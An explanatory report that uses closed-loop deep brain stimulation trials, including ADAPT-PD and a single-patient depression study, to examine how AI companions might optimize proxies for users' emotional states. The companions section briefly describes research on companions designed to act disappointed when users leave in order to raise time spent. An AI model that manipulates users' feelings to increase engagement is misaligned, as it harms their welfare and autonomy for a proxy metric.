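# What closed-loop neurostimulation teaches about AI systems that optimize users' physiological states

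## What closed-loop stimulators and AI companions are

A closed-loop neurostimulator is an implanted medical device that measures a signal from the nervous system and adjusts its electrical stimulation in response. Doctors use these devices to treat epilepsy, chronic pain and Parkinson's disease. A few research groups have also tried them in depression and other psychiatric disorders, where the device regulates, roughly, how the patient feels. An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for emotional support or an ongoing relationship. It acts through words, but it can also take measurements of a person and choose its actions based on how they change those measurements. Either system becomes an affect-optimizing system when it chooses actions based on their measured or predicted effect on a user's emotional state.

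### Deep brain stimulation

Many of these devices deliver deep brain stimulation (DBS), the electrical stimulation of a chosen brain region through implanted electrodes. *Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS)*, a patient guide from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, describes the hardware. A thin insulated wire, the lead, enters the brain through a small opening in the skull. A second wire under the skin connects it to a battery pack, usually near the collarbone, which generates the pulses. The placement of the lead depends on the illness. For Parkinson's disease, it often goes in the subthalamic nucleus, which helps direct how the body prepares to move. For essential tremor, it often goes in the thalamus, which relays information about movement and sensation. After the operation, a doctor programs the pulses, and finding good settings may take several visits. DBS controls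 symptoms but does not slow the underlying disease.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved DBS in 1997, and Parkinson's disease is still its most common use. According to *Best practices for clinical trials of deep brain stimulation for neuropsychiatric indications*, the FDA also permits DBS for dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions) and obsessive-compulsive disorder under a humanitarian exemption, which requires less proof of effectiveness than ordinary approval. The FDA has since approved DBS for epilepsy, but not for depression. In *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) report antidepressant effects from early studies in which everyone knew who was receiving stimulation, but they say placebo-controlled trials are still needed.

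Current spreads beyond the region a surgeon targets. NINDS lists behavioural changes among the possible side effects and notes that DBS for a movement disorder may also affect mood or personality. So even a device for tremor can raise questions about authenticity, the degree to which a person's feelings, traits or choices are their own. Patients keep some control because they carry a programmer that can switch the device off, and in some cases the doctor sets it so that they can also make small adjustments to the stimulation. The extent of this control is a question of agency, which is a person's capacity to direct their own actions and states, and their experience of doing so.

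### Open and closed loops

Conventional DBS is open-loop, which means the settings stay fixed, whatever the brain is doing, until a clinician or patient changes them. According to *Advances in closed-loop deep brain stimulation devices*, a neurologist revises the settings every 3 to 12 months.

"Open loop" is a slightly misleading name, because there is a feedback loop, but it is very slow and depends on clinic visits. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*, Marks, Piper and colleagues describe a "clinician-in-the-loop". The patient reports how things have gone since the last visit, and the clinician weighs symptom relief against side effects and changes the program.

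A closed-loop (adaptive) stimulator adjusts its own output in response to a signal it measures. An automatic insulin pump works on the same principle. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, an algorithm compares the reading with a desired level, and the pump delivers more or less insulin. The next reading reflects both that dose and anything the patient has eaten since, and the cycle repeats. An open-loop version would deliver the same dose every morning, regardless of what the patient ate.

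Closed-loop stimulation is already routine treatment for some conditions. One implant for epilepsy monitors the surface of the brain for the electrical pattern that precedes a seizure and sends brief pulses to where the seizure starts. Lu and Miao (2026) explain in *Closed-loop neuromodulation* that spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain measure the cord's response to each pulse and adjust the output to keep the treatment steady when the patient changes posture. In February 2025, the device manufacturer Medtronic announced FDA approval of the first adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) system for Parkinson's disease (Medtronic, 2025).

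There is far less evidence on psychiatric uses. Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues (2025), in *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, screened 583 articles published up to February 2024 and found five that met their criteria, on depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating. None of the five studies had more than five participants, and the depression study had one.

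Terminology varies between authors. Langbein and colleagues use "responsive" only for a device that gives a fixed-length burst after a triggering event, as the epilepsy implant does, and "adaptive" for one that keeps adjusting its settings as the signal changes. Lu and Miao use both words as synonyms for "closed-loop".

### The loop in five parts

Engineers divide the loop in slightly different ways, but five parts are enough to describe it: a sensor, a biomarker, a controller, the stimulation, and the person. Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease is one example.

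The sensor is a set of electrodes in the brain. The electrodes record signals on the order of microvolts, which heartbeats, movement and the device's own pulses can easily drown out. Software filters the recording and reduces it to a biomarker, a measurable bodily signal that stands for a symptom or state. In Parkinson's disease, the biomarker is usually the power, or strength, of the beta rhythm, which is brain activity at 13 to 30 cycles per second. Beta power correlates with difficulty in moving. The sections that follow use *y* for the value of the biomarker.

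The controller is the rule or algorithm that turns the measured signal into an action. It compares *y* with a target *y\**, the value or range that it tries to reach or keep, and the difference between them is the error:

*e* = *y* − *y\**

Soleimani, Nitsche and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between brain and electrical stimulation*, describe what follows. When the error is zero, the stimulation stays as it is. When it is not, the controller searches for settings that would make it smaller. The controller may be as simple as a threshold (stimulate whenever beta power exceeds a certain level) or may tune the output continuously. In either case its output is an action *u*, for instance a rise in current of a given size:

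*u* = *C*(*y*, *y\**)

where *C* is the controller's rule. The stimulator delivers *u*, the person's brain changes, and the sensor takes a new reading.

Engineers design every part of the loop except the person. Soleimani and colleagues, following control theory, call the brain "the plant", meaning the thing under control. But much besides the controller's input, *u*, affects the measured output, *y*. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers, lists meals, changes of position, other treatments, daily rhythms and the progress of the disease among the things that can alter a patient's response. A loop can also malfunction when every component is intact. Marks and colleagues warn that the adjustments a closed-loop system makes to hold a signal near its set value may themselves make the system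 unstable.

The last symbol, *W*, stands for the person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. The central problem is that *W* does not appear in the controller's formula. The device measures *y*, not *W*. It can hold *y* perfectly at *y\** while the person does well, does badly, or slowly gets worse, and its readings will be the same in each case unless the change in welfare shows up in *y*. The definition of "biomarker" used in US medical regulation includes the same distinction. In the glossary of the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a biomarker is "not a measure of how an individual feels, functions, or survives".

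How much this matters depends on the signal. Glucose is not the same as welfare either, but doctors know well what too much or too little does to the body. Mood is harder, partly because even a correct reading would not show whether the person is doing well. Hypomania, for example, is a state of raised mood, energy and impulsiveness that is milder than mania. A person in that state may feel wonderful and say so sincerely while making decisions they will regret for years, and a device that tracked felt mood perfectly would still record a success.

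Closing the loop therefore trades breadth of information for frequency. A clinician sees the patient only a few times a year, but can hear about sleep, a marriage, or an unusual new enthusiasm for gambling. The controller measures one narrow signal continuously. FDA asks manufacturers to identify cases where accepted care relies on a comprehensive assessment of the patient but the device will use a single measured variable. People with adaptive stimulators still see their doctors, who can revise *y\** or the rule *C*, so *W* can still influence the system, but only as slowly as before.

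### Proxy, drift and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of what matters. In the loop above, *y* is a proxy for *W*, usually through two steps. For example, beta power stands for stiffness and slowness, and relief from these stands for a better life.

Medicine has a stricter version of this idea, the surrogate endpoint, which clinical trials use in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A "candidate" surrogate is still under evaluation, a "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a "validated" one has strong clinical evidence that changing it predicts a specific benefit. Studies of one to five patients cannot validate a surrogate, so the brain signals in the psychiatric work are at best promising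 proxies.

In this report, drift means a growing gap between how well a system meets its target and how well the person fares. Engineers also use the word for a slow change in the recorded signal, which can happen when an electrode shifts or a device ages. That change may be one cause of the gap, but the gap can also grow when the hardware works perfectly.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Researchers may find that *y* and *W* are correlated when nobody is trying to change *y*, but a controller may then change *y* in ways that leave *W* where it was.

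### AI companions and what they may optimize

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) distinguishes AI companions from other conversational systems by the social companionship they offer, which may be a friendship, a mentorship, a family tie or a romance. Replika, one of the best-known products, can project the companion into the user's room. Another product, Nika AI, follows a conversation of more than fifty exchanges with a journal entry describing the companion's "feelings" about the conversation.

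Definitions of AI companions differ on whether to include general-purpose chatbots. *Frictionless Love* (2026) groups ChatGPT with Character.ai and Replika, and *Large Language Lovers* (2026) points out that people form relationships with general-purpose chatbots whose makers did not expressly design them for that purpose. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship and excludes those that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The State of California's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) bases its definition on whether a system is capable of meeting a user's social needs. The broader usage better suits a comparison with stimulators, because a system's effect on a person does not depend on how its maker advertised it. Here, an AI companion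 is a conversational AI system designed or used for emotional support or an ongoing relationship.

In the loop, the companion's action *u* is what it says, when it says it, and whether it starts the conversation. Its signal *y* could be any of three quite different quantities.

The signal could be a bodily one from a wearable device, such as heart rate. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa system that combines heart rate, tone of voice and text to build a "digital twin" (a running computer model) of the user and offer support before the user asks.

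The signal *y* could be a model's estimate of an emotion, perhaps a sadness score, inferred from the user's words, voice or face. The New York statute's definition of "emotional recognition algorithms" covers sentiment analysis for text, voice analysis for audio, and analysis of facial movement or gait for video. With this kind of estimate, a miserable user who types cheerfully will be scored as cheerful. But text can also include the user's own statement that things are going badly, which no electrode can pick up.

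The measure could also be behavioural, such as the ratings users give or the time they spend. A rating at least reflects the user's judgement, though often only of the last reply. Time spent leaves that judgement out, so four hours of conversation count the same whether they got someone through a bad night or took the place of dinner with a friend. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites research on companions designed to act disappointed when users leave. If time spent is *y*, a show of disappointment is a *u* that may well raise it. This feature is consistent with optimizing for time, but does not prove that a company does so. Behavioural measures can also work more slowly, when a developer trains the next version of a model on them. The loop then runs through a company and a great many users at once.

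Of the signals an AI companion might use, only a bodily one can create a physiological loop, and only if the companion uses it to regulate the body. The FDA defines a physiologic closed-loop device as one that uses feedback from a sensor on the body to adjust or maintain a physiologic variable. A companion that reads heart rate only to guess that its user is upset has a physiological sensor but no physiological loop. To have one, it would need to choose its words to bring the heart rate to some target *y\**, and Popa does not describe UbiMyTherapist as doing this. The FDA definition also requires the device to deliver or remove "energy or article", such as a drug or a gas, and conversation is hardly either. A companion that did steer its user's pulse would therefore have the structure of a physiological loop but would not clearly fall into the regulatory category.

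Loops that run on inferred emotion or on behaviour are still feedback loops, and their proxies can fail just as a stimulator's can. They may also lack a target level to reach and hold, which every stimulator described above has. An insulin pump delivers less insulin when glucose falls to the set value, but a system that only maximizes time spent has no *y\** at which to stop.

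## How an adaptive stimulator decides when to act

Researchers have tested adaptive DBS most thoroughly in Parkinson's disease, where its controllers follow short rules. Most people with Parkinson's take levodopa, a drug that replaces the dopamine their brains no longer make. Each dose controls symptoms for a few hours ("on" time) and then wears off ("off" time). Too much treatment causes involuntary writhing or jerking, called dyskinesia. A fixed stimulation setting may therefore give too little current when the drug has worn off and too much when it peaks.

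### The beta rhythm as a signal

Beta power, the usual biomarker, tends to be high in off time and low in on time, and both levodopa and stimulation lower it. The electrode that records it sits in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus, another movement region where surgeons place leads. It picks up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of nearby nerve cells. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly 95% of patients have a detectable beta rhythm when off medication.

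Beta power is a rough proxy for symptoms. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), reports that beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients. This is less of a problem for the controller than it seems, because it compares a patient's beta power only with earlier recordings from the same patient. Still, beta tracks slowness and stiffness much better than tremor, and its links with mood and sleep are weak and inconsistent.

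According to Stanslaski and colleagues, Medtronic's Percept device samples the field potential 250 times a second and calculates the power in a 5 Hz band around the patient's strongest peak. Clinicians could choose any peak between 8 and 30 Hz, and about three in ten of those they picked with patients off medication were in the slower alpha range, even though the signal is called "beta".

### Two rules for changing the current

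Let *y* be that power, as before, and let *A* be the amplitude, the strength of the current. A clinician fixes a minimum amplitude *A₁* and a maximum *A₂*. In single-threshold mode, the target is one value, *y\**:

- If *y* stays above *y\**, raise *A* to *A₂*.
- If *y* stays below *y\**, lower *A* to *A₁*.

In dual-threshold mode, the target is a range with a lower edge *y₁* and an upper edge *y₂*:

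- If *y* is above *y₂*, raise *A* gradually, but not beyond *A₂*.
- If *y* is between *y₁* and *y₂*, leave *A* alone.
- If *y* is below *y₁*, lower *A* gradually, but not beyond *A₁*.

The two modes adjust the current at very different speeds. By default, single-threshold mode takes 250 milliseconds to move the current between its limits. The signal must first stay on one side of the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds, which keeps brief fluctuations from triggering a change. Beta activity comes in bursts, and those longer than half a second are associated with worse symptoms, so this mode is meant to shorten them. Dual-threshold mode works at a pace that suits the slow rise and fall of medication, raising the current over 2.5 minutes and lowering it over 5. Clinicians can set either time from 1 to 10 minutes.

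A patient in dual-threshold mode, with limits of 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps, might take a pill at eight in the morning. By eleven the drug is wearing off, *y* climbs past *y₂*, and the current starts to rise. The extra current lowers beta. If *y* is back inside the range when the current reaches 2.6 milliamps, the current stays there. When the next pill takes effect, *y* falls below *y₁* and the current drops back towards 2.0. In single-threshold mode, the same patient's current would keep jumping between 2.0 and 3.0. Some patients feel fast changes as tingling, which clinicians watch for when they set up the device.

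### The limits that clinicians set

Clinicians find the amplitude limits by examining the patient. They test for the maximum while the patient is off medication, looking for the highest safe amplitude that controls symptoms with the fewest side effects. They test for the minimum while the patient is on medication, looking for the lowest amplitude that still controls symptoms.

The clinician uses the current limits to set the thresholds. For dual-threshold mode, the clinician holds the current at *A₁* for 30 seconds with the patient off medication, then at *A₂* for another 30 seconds. The average beta power at *A₁* becomes *y₂*, and the average at *A₂* becomes *y₁*. For single-threshold mode, the clinician measures beta power at zero current and at *A₂*, and the default threshold lies 75% of the way between the two measurements. Once medication has taken effect, the clinician examines the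 patient again and adjusts the minimum current so that symptoms do not break through.

The controller's target range is the beta power that corresponds to two stimulation amplitudes a clinician has already judged acceptable for this patient, so nobody needs to know what a healthy level of beta would be. The target therefore partly reflects that clinician's judgement.

Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that interference from heartbeats or movement can wrongly trigger or suppress stimulation. The limits also reduce the harm these errors can do, because a false reading can only move the current within a range the clinician has approved. This protection is incomplete because the clinician tests the maximum while the patient is off medication, and the same current may still cause dyskinesia after a fresh dose of levodopa. The minimum keeps the current from falling to zero, as it could in earlier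 adaptive systems. In at least one study of those systems, patients' symptoms sometimes came back.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of these rules, the ADAPT-PD trial. Medtronic, which makes the device, funded the trial. It enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe, 48 of them men, with an average age of 62. All of them were already stable on continuous (open-loop) DBS, so the trial tested a switch to adaptive DBS rather than its use as a first treatment.

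Participants first spent 30 days on their usual continuous settings. Clinicians then programmed the adaptive modes and had up to two months to adjust them. Participants who tolerated both modes spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which was which, while those who tolerated only one spent 30 days in that mode. Participants could then continue in the mode of their choice for about ten months.

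Only the comparison between the two adaptive modes was randomized and blinded. Every patient switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation and knew when the switch happened, so the trial as a whole was open-label (patients and doctors knew the treatment) and non-randomized.

In an earlier conference abstract, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, Bronte-Stewart reports that 45 of 52 participants had at least one workable mode and that 30 tolerated both. That left 40 people to evaluate in dual-threshold mode and 35 in single-threshold mode.

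The trial's primary endpoint was hours of "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia. According to Medtronic's overview of the trial, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, participants recorded their state in a diary every half hour, around the clock, for at least three days in a row. For each mode to succeed, at least half the participants had to do no worse, within a margin, than on continuous DBS.

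The original plan allowed a loss of on time of up to one standard deviation of the difference between the two treatments. The conference abstract reports standard deviations of 3.6 hours for single-threshold mode and 3.0 for dual, so a patient who lost almost three good hours a day could still have counted as a success. In that abstract, 92% and 95% of participants had "similar" on time. The figures are 79% and 91% in the published article, which uses a two-hour margin that the investigators chose after the fact. A margin chosen late is usually suspect because it may favor the result. This one made the result look slightly worse, though two hours a day is still a generous margin for calling a treatment "no worse".

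The table shows the results by mode. The average changes and adverse events come from Medtronic's overview, the counts of patients who did better or worse from Koeglsperger and colleagues, and the choices for follow-up from the conference abstract.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Participants evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Met the two-hour criterion | 79% | 91% |
| Average change in good on time, per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
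| Patients with more / less good on time than on continuous DBS | 13 / 16 | 22 / 13 |
| Patients with stimulation-related adverse events during evaluation | 8 | 5 |
| Patients who chose the mode for follow-up | 17 | 27 |

The modes did not differ significantly on the primary endpoint. Medtronic treats a change of more than one hour as clinically meaningful, and on average dual-threshold mode reached that mark while single-threshold mode did not. But results varied widely between people, and about a third of those in dual-threshold mode had fewer good hours than before.

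Side effects clustered in the set-up period. HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD* reports 60 stimulation-related adverse events in that phase, all but one of which, a case of insomnia, were resolved by reprogramming. Most were worsening Parkinson's symptoms (12 patients) or dyskinesia (13 patients), roughly as one would expect from thresholds that let the current go too low or too high. No adverse event during the evaluation months was serious, and the investigators saw no serious device-related events during the long follow-up.

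At the end of the evaluation, 44 of the 45 participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Cleveland Clinic's *Trial: Adaptive DBS Is Tolerable, Effective and Safe*, an account from one of the trial sites, adds that 40 later accepted extended access. Medtronic presents the 44 as "98% preferred" adaptive DBS, but when the investigators asked about preference directly, somewhat more than two-thirds expressed a strong or moderate one. Neither figure includes the people who had left because they could not tolerate either mode.

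Clinicians used the share of the day that a patient's beta power spent within the thresholds to tune the stimulator, but beta power did not count towards success. A patient with well-controlled beta whose diary recorded bad symptoms would rightly have counted as a failure.

The measures that did count are not fully consistent either. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that quality-of-life scores stayed the same, and that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive DBS even though they had less good on-time with it. They suggest that these patients may have valued something the diary doesn't record, such as steadier days or a greater feeling of control. That is plausible, but patients who knew they had the newer treatment may also have expected to like it.

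The lack of a randomized comparison with continuous DBS matters most here. Medtronic states that it "cannot conclude superiority" over continuous stimulation. A comparison matters partly because expectation can inflate the measured benefit. An early laboratory protocol, *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, reports that adaptive stimulation improved motor scores by 66% in unblinded assessments and 50% in blinded ones. The gap is large, though part of it may arise because the blinded raters worked from video and could not score rigidity.

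The average gain of 1.3 hours might also reflect the extra attention given to the adaptive settings. These were adjusted for up to two months, while the continuous settings were the ones participants arrived with. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that reprogramming a continuous stimulator seems to bring gains of similar size, although good data are scarce. A fairer test would retune both treatments with equal care and assign them in random order, without telling patients which they had. Until someone runs such a test on this scale, the gain might come from the feedback loop or from a better choice of current that could have stayed fixed.

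### A different signal at home

A much smaller trial, reported in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024), did include that comparison. It recruited four men who were getting DBS implants for fluctuating symptoms. Each received both adaptive and continuous stimulation in a blinded, randomized crossover, after clinicians had optimized the continuous settings.

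The researchers searched for the right signal instead of assuming it was beta. They recorded brain activity during the men's daily lives and looked for what best distinguished periods of high and low dopamine, along with the symptoms that accompanied each. In all four men, the best marker was gamma, a faster rhythm at roughly 60 to 90 Hz, in the subthalamic nucleus or the motor cortex.

Oehrn explained the surprise in an interview with PsyPost. Earlier laboratory findings that favoured beta came mostly from patients who were off medication with their stimulators off. At home, the stimulator runs all day and medication levels rise and fall. Stimulation suppresses beta, leaving a weaker signal to track, but it "entrains" the gamma rhythm, which means that gamma locks on to the stimulation, typically at about half its frequency. With 130 pulses a second, gamma would appear near 65 Hz. A clinic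 recording made with the stimulator off could not have revealed this signal. Gamma rises when medication is working, whereas beta falls, so a controller that tracks gamma must lower the current when the signal rises.

Each man named the symptom that bothered him most. UCSF's *Taming Parkinson’s Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (2024), the university's own announcement, says that adaptive stimulation reduced these symptoms by 50% compared with continuous DBS. The published abstract also reports better quality of life. Participants could leave the adaptive mode themselves with a hand-held device.

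The trial shows that gamma can be the better signal, but four patients are too few to show how often it is. Each man needed months of specialist calibration. Three of the four correctly guessed when they were on adaptive stimulation, so the blinding did not fully hold. They guessed because they felt better, which is less worrying than if they had felt a sensation from the stimulator.

Other recordings also suggest that a signal can change once treatment begins. Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, studied 35 people as they sat, stood and walked. Without treatment, gamma power rose with each increase in activity, while power in the upper beta band fell. With levodopa and stimulation, the pattern was the same but much weaker. Power in the lower beta band rose in some people, fell in some and did not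 change consistently in others.

Beta can still be useful, and many ADAPT-PD participants did well with stimulation guided by it. But these findings are a reason not to rely on a clinic recording alone. ADAPT-PD based its initial set-up mainly on examinations in the clinic, whereas Medtronic now says clinicians can use recordings from daily life from the start.

### Stimulation timed to each step

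Beta-based control is harder during walking because voluntary, repetitive movement suppresses beta, making it a poor guide to where a person is in a stride. Walking also often remains poor even when continuous DBS has relieved other symptoms. Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease*, built a controller that adjusts stimulation within each step. It stimulates at half the patient's usual amplitude and rises to the full amplitude while the leg opposite the stimulated side of the brain swings forward.

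The researchers searched every frequency band between 2.5 and 50 Hz for a signal of the swing, both in the pallidum and on the surface of the brain, in five patients. The best band differed between patients and even between the two halves of one patient's brain. These individually chosen bands usually identified the swing more accurately than the standard ones. In one hemisphere, the best band was a narrow one at 42 to 44 Hz, well outside beta.

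The primary outcome was whether the team could find such a signal and use it to control a stimulator, which they did in all five patients. This technical success did not guarantee a benefit to the patient. In clinic tests, adaptive stimulation made steps more symmetrical across the group, but one man's step length varied about 31% more than it did on continuous DBS.

Three patients then tried three settings at home in a double-blind comparison, spending 8 to 10 days on each. The settings were continuous DBS, current that rose during the swing, and current that fell during the swing. The patients kept diaries of falls, freezing (when the feet seem stuck to the floor) and other symptoms. They were significantly more likely to report fewer falls with the rising current. The odds ratio was 4.35, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20.22, so the true effect could be almost nothing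 or very large. One patient never fell under any setting, so the result comes from the other two.

Freezing did not improve for the group, and one man fell less often with the rising current but froze more often. Patients also rated their stiffness as worse under both adaptive settings. Louie and colleagues could detect that trade-off because they asked about stiffness as well as walking. The stimulator's control signal carried information only about leg swing.

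## How a brain signal is turned into a measure of mood

A neurologist can check a Parkinson's controller by watching how the patient moves. If beta power falls and the patient still moves slowly, beta power is an incomplete measure of the symptoms. Depression has no outward sign as dependable as slow movement, so researchers must calibrate a brain signal for mood against patients' self-ratings and clinicians' judgements from interviews.

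*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021), the only depression study in Langbein and colleagues' review, shows how this works. It describes a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had failed to help her. She scored 36 on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which is scored by a clinician, and the team counted a score below 10 as remission.

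### Ten days of recordings and ratings

In October 2019, surgeons at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) placed ten temporary electrodes in mood-related regions on both sides of a patient's brain. The team recorded from them for ten days, during which she rated her symptoms 335 times. She marked her depression and anxiety on separate visual analogue scales, which are lines running from "none" to "worst". She also answered the HAMD-6, a six-item version of the Hamilton depression scale that covers sadness, guilt, apathy, fatigue, anxiety and energy.

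Researchers can find a brain signal for mood only if the person's mood changes while they are recording. The team therefore had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media so that her mood would vary. Her trial, PReSiDio, also requires candidates' scores on the HAMD-6 depression scale to vary by at least two points over three days of testing, according to *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. The method may not suit people whose depression is severe and rarely varies.

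A clustering algorithm sorted her ratings into two states, high and low symptom severity. The researchers then took 35 recordings of 15 minutes each, made at rest and at least an hour away from any stimulation, and measured the power in six frequency bands at each site. They trained a statistical model to classify her state from these measurements.

Gamma power in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, was enough by itself to identify the state correctly 77% of the time. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.82, meaning the model would rank a random high-severity recording above a random low-severity one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Higher gamma power was associated with worse symptoms. In the Parkinson's patients of the previous section, higher gamma power in the movement regions indicated that medication was working, so the same frequency band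 can mean different things in different parts of the brain.

One version of the model selected from 60 combinations of region and band, and another from 246 combinations of electrode contact and band. With only 35 recordings, some combinations would match the ratings by luck. To guard against this, the team tested each model on a fifth of the recordings, which it had not used for training, and compared the results with those of models trained on shuffled labels. More convincing evidence came later, when gamma recorded through a new set of electrodes again tracked her symptoms.

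The electrodes could also stimulate the brain. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) reports that stimulating some sites eased her anxiety, while others raised her energy or restored her pleasure in everyday things, and that the effect depended on her state of mind at the time. Stimulating the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum (VC/VS), part of the brain's reward circuitry, helped most consistently, improving her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. Single pulses there also evoked a stronger response in the amygdala than elsewhere in the network, so treatment at the VC/VS could plausibly affect the amygdala, where the signal was measured.

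### Six seconds for each detection

Surgeons removed the temporary electrodes and, in a second operation, implanted the NeuroPace RNS System, a device that US regulators have approved for epilepsy. One lead went into the right amygdala to record and another into the right VC/VS to stimulate. For about two and a half months the device only recorded, while the team adjusted its detector. The finished controller was a threshold rule. If *y* is amygdala gamma and *y\** the threshold, then:

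- If *y* exceeds *y\** and the device has delivered fewer than 300 bursts since 7 a.m., stimulate for 6 seconds.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

Unlike the Parkinson's controllers, which adjust the strength of the current, this one controls only when to deliver a burst of fixed size. This makes it "responsive" in Langbein and colleagues' narrow sense.

The team chose the burst by testing durations from 6 to 36 seconds while holding total stimulation time constant. They wanted an effective burst that she could not feel, so it would not interrupt her day. Six seconds at 1 milliamp met both conditions. At 2 milliamps, or at a different pair of contacts, she noticed the stimulation and in some trials responded less well.

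On day 74 the team switched on closed-loop treatment. By the next morning her HAMD-6 score had dropped from 12 to 1. Her MADRS score fell from 33 just before treatment to 14 after 12 days, and was below 10 several months later. Scangos and colleagues call the speed and size of this response highly unusual, since relief from DBS for depression can take months.

The report doesn't establish how much of her improvement came from the stimulation, because it includes no sham period of closed-loop treatment, in which the device would have stayed off without her knowing. She did not know the site or settings of the stimulation, but the clinicians who rated her sometimes did. There were also only two or three ratings from the week before treatment, compared with about thirty from the week after. However, she had already lived with the implant for over two months and still scored 33, so surgery and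 attention alone had not cured her. Only about 3.5% of people with depression this resistant reach remission in a year of usual care. The stimulation probably did help her, but it is unclear whether triggering it by gamma activity mattered.

### What the signal explains

Once the detector was ready, the team collected 18 ten-minute recordings over seven days, each followed by ratings. They compared the ratings with the number of detections in each recording. They had also compared ratings with gamma power. The table gives *r*², the share of variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

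| Rating | *r*² with gamma power | *r*² with number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (visual analogue scale) | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Anxiety (visual analogue scale) | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| HAMD-6 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The right-hand column matters more for treatment, because the device acts on detections. An *r*² of 0.59 between a brain signal and a mood rating is high, but it leaves 41% of the variation in her self-rated depression unexplained. Some of that may be noise in the recording or in the ratings, since a person can mark the same mood at 60 in the morning and 70 in the afternoon. The rest could be depression that does not show in the right amygdala, in which case the device would stay off during some of her bad hours. Noise in the ratings would do her no harm, but the *r*² alone is not enough to work out how much of the 41% comes from each source.

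Detections also followed anxiety almost as closely as depression (0.52 against 0.59). With only 18 recordings, that difference is too small to be meaningful, so the detector may respond to distress in general.

The team also compared daily detections with daily depression ratings over two months. They used dynamic time warping, a method that stretches two series so that a rise in one can match a rise in the other a few days earlier or later. The real series matched better than nearly all of 10,000 scrambled versions. This is good evidence that the detections and her depression were connected in ordinary life, but because the method allows shifts of a few days, it cannot show that she felt worse at the moment of a detection.

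### The daily dose

The device made 468 detections on an average day, and the cap allowed 300 treatments. At the cap, the dose was

300 × 6 seconds = 1,800 seconds = 30 minutes,

or about 2% of the day. The share of detections that went untreated on an average day was

(468 − 300) / 468 = 168 / 468 ≈ 36%.

Over many days, the share of detections left untreated would have been higher, because treatments unused on quiet days cannot be carried over to busy ones. With a limit of 300 treatments a day, for example, a day with 200 detections leaves none untreated and a day with 700 leaves 400, or 44% of the two-day total. Calculating from the average of 450 detections a day would give only a third.

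She reached the cap on 81% of days, on average at 7:40 in the evening, and then received no stimulation until 7 the next morning. The team had set the cap because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep. Amygdala gamma did not indicate this problem, so people had to notice it and add a limit to the rule.

She recovered even though the device did not respond to more than a third of the detections. Perhaps 30 minutes of stimulation a day was enough, or perhaps many detections did not mark moments when she needed it. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In her first treated week her HAMD-6 score averaged 1.6, which is close to no symptoms, yet the detector still fired at least 300 times on most days of treatment. A single detection therefore cannot mean that she was depressed at that moment, and at most the number of detections was higher on worse days.

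The cap also made her treatment more regular than "closed-loop" suggests. Three hundred bursts between 7 a.m. and 7:40 p.m. average about one every two and a half minutes, so a simple timer could have delivered almost the same dose.

### Five trials on cause and effect

A correlation between gamma and mood does not show that lowering gamma improves mood. To test whether the two at least changed together under treatment, Scangos and colleagues looked back at the ten-day mapping stage, which included five stimulation trials with both usable recordings and ratings. Gamma fell in the two trials in which the patient's symptoms improved, and did not fall in the other three.

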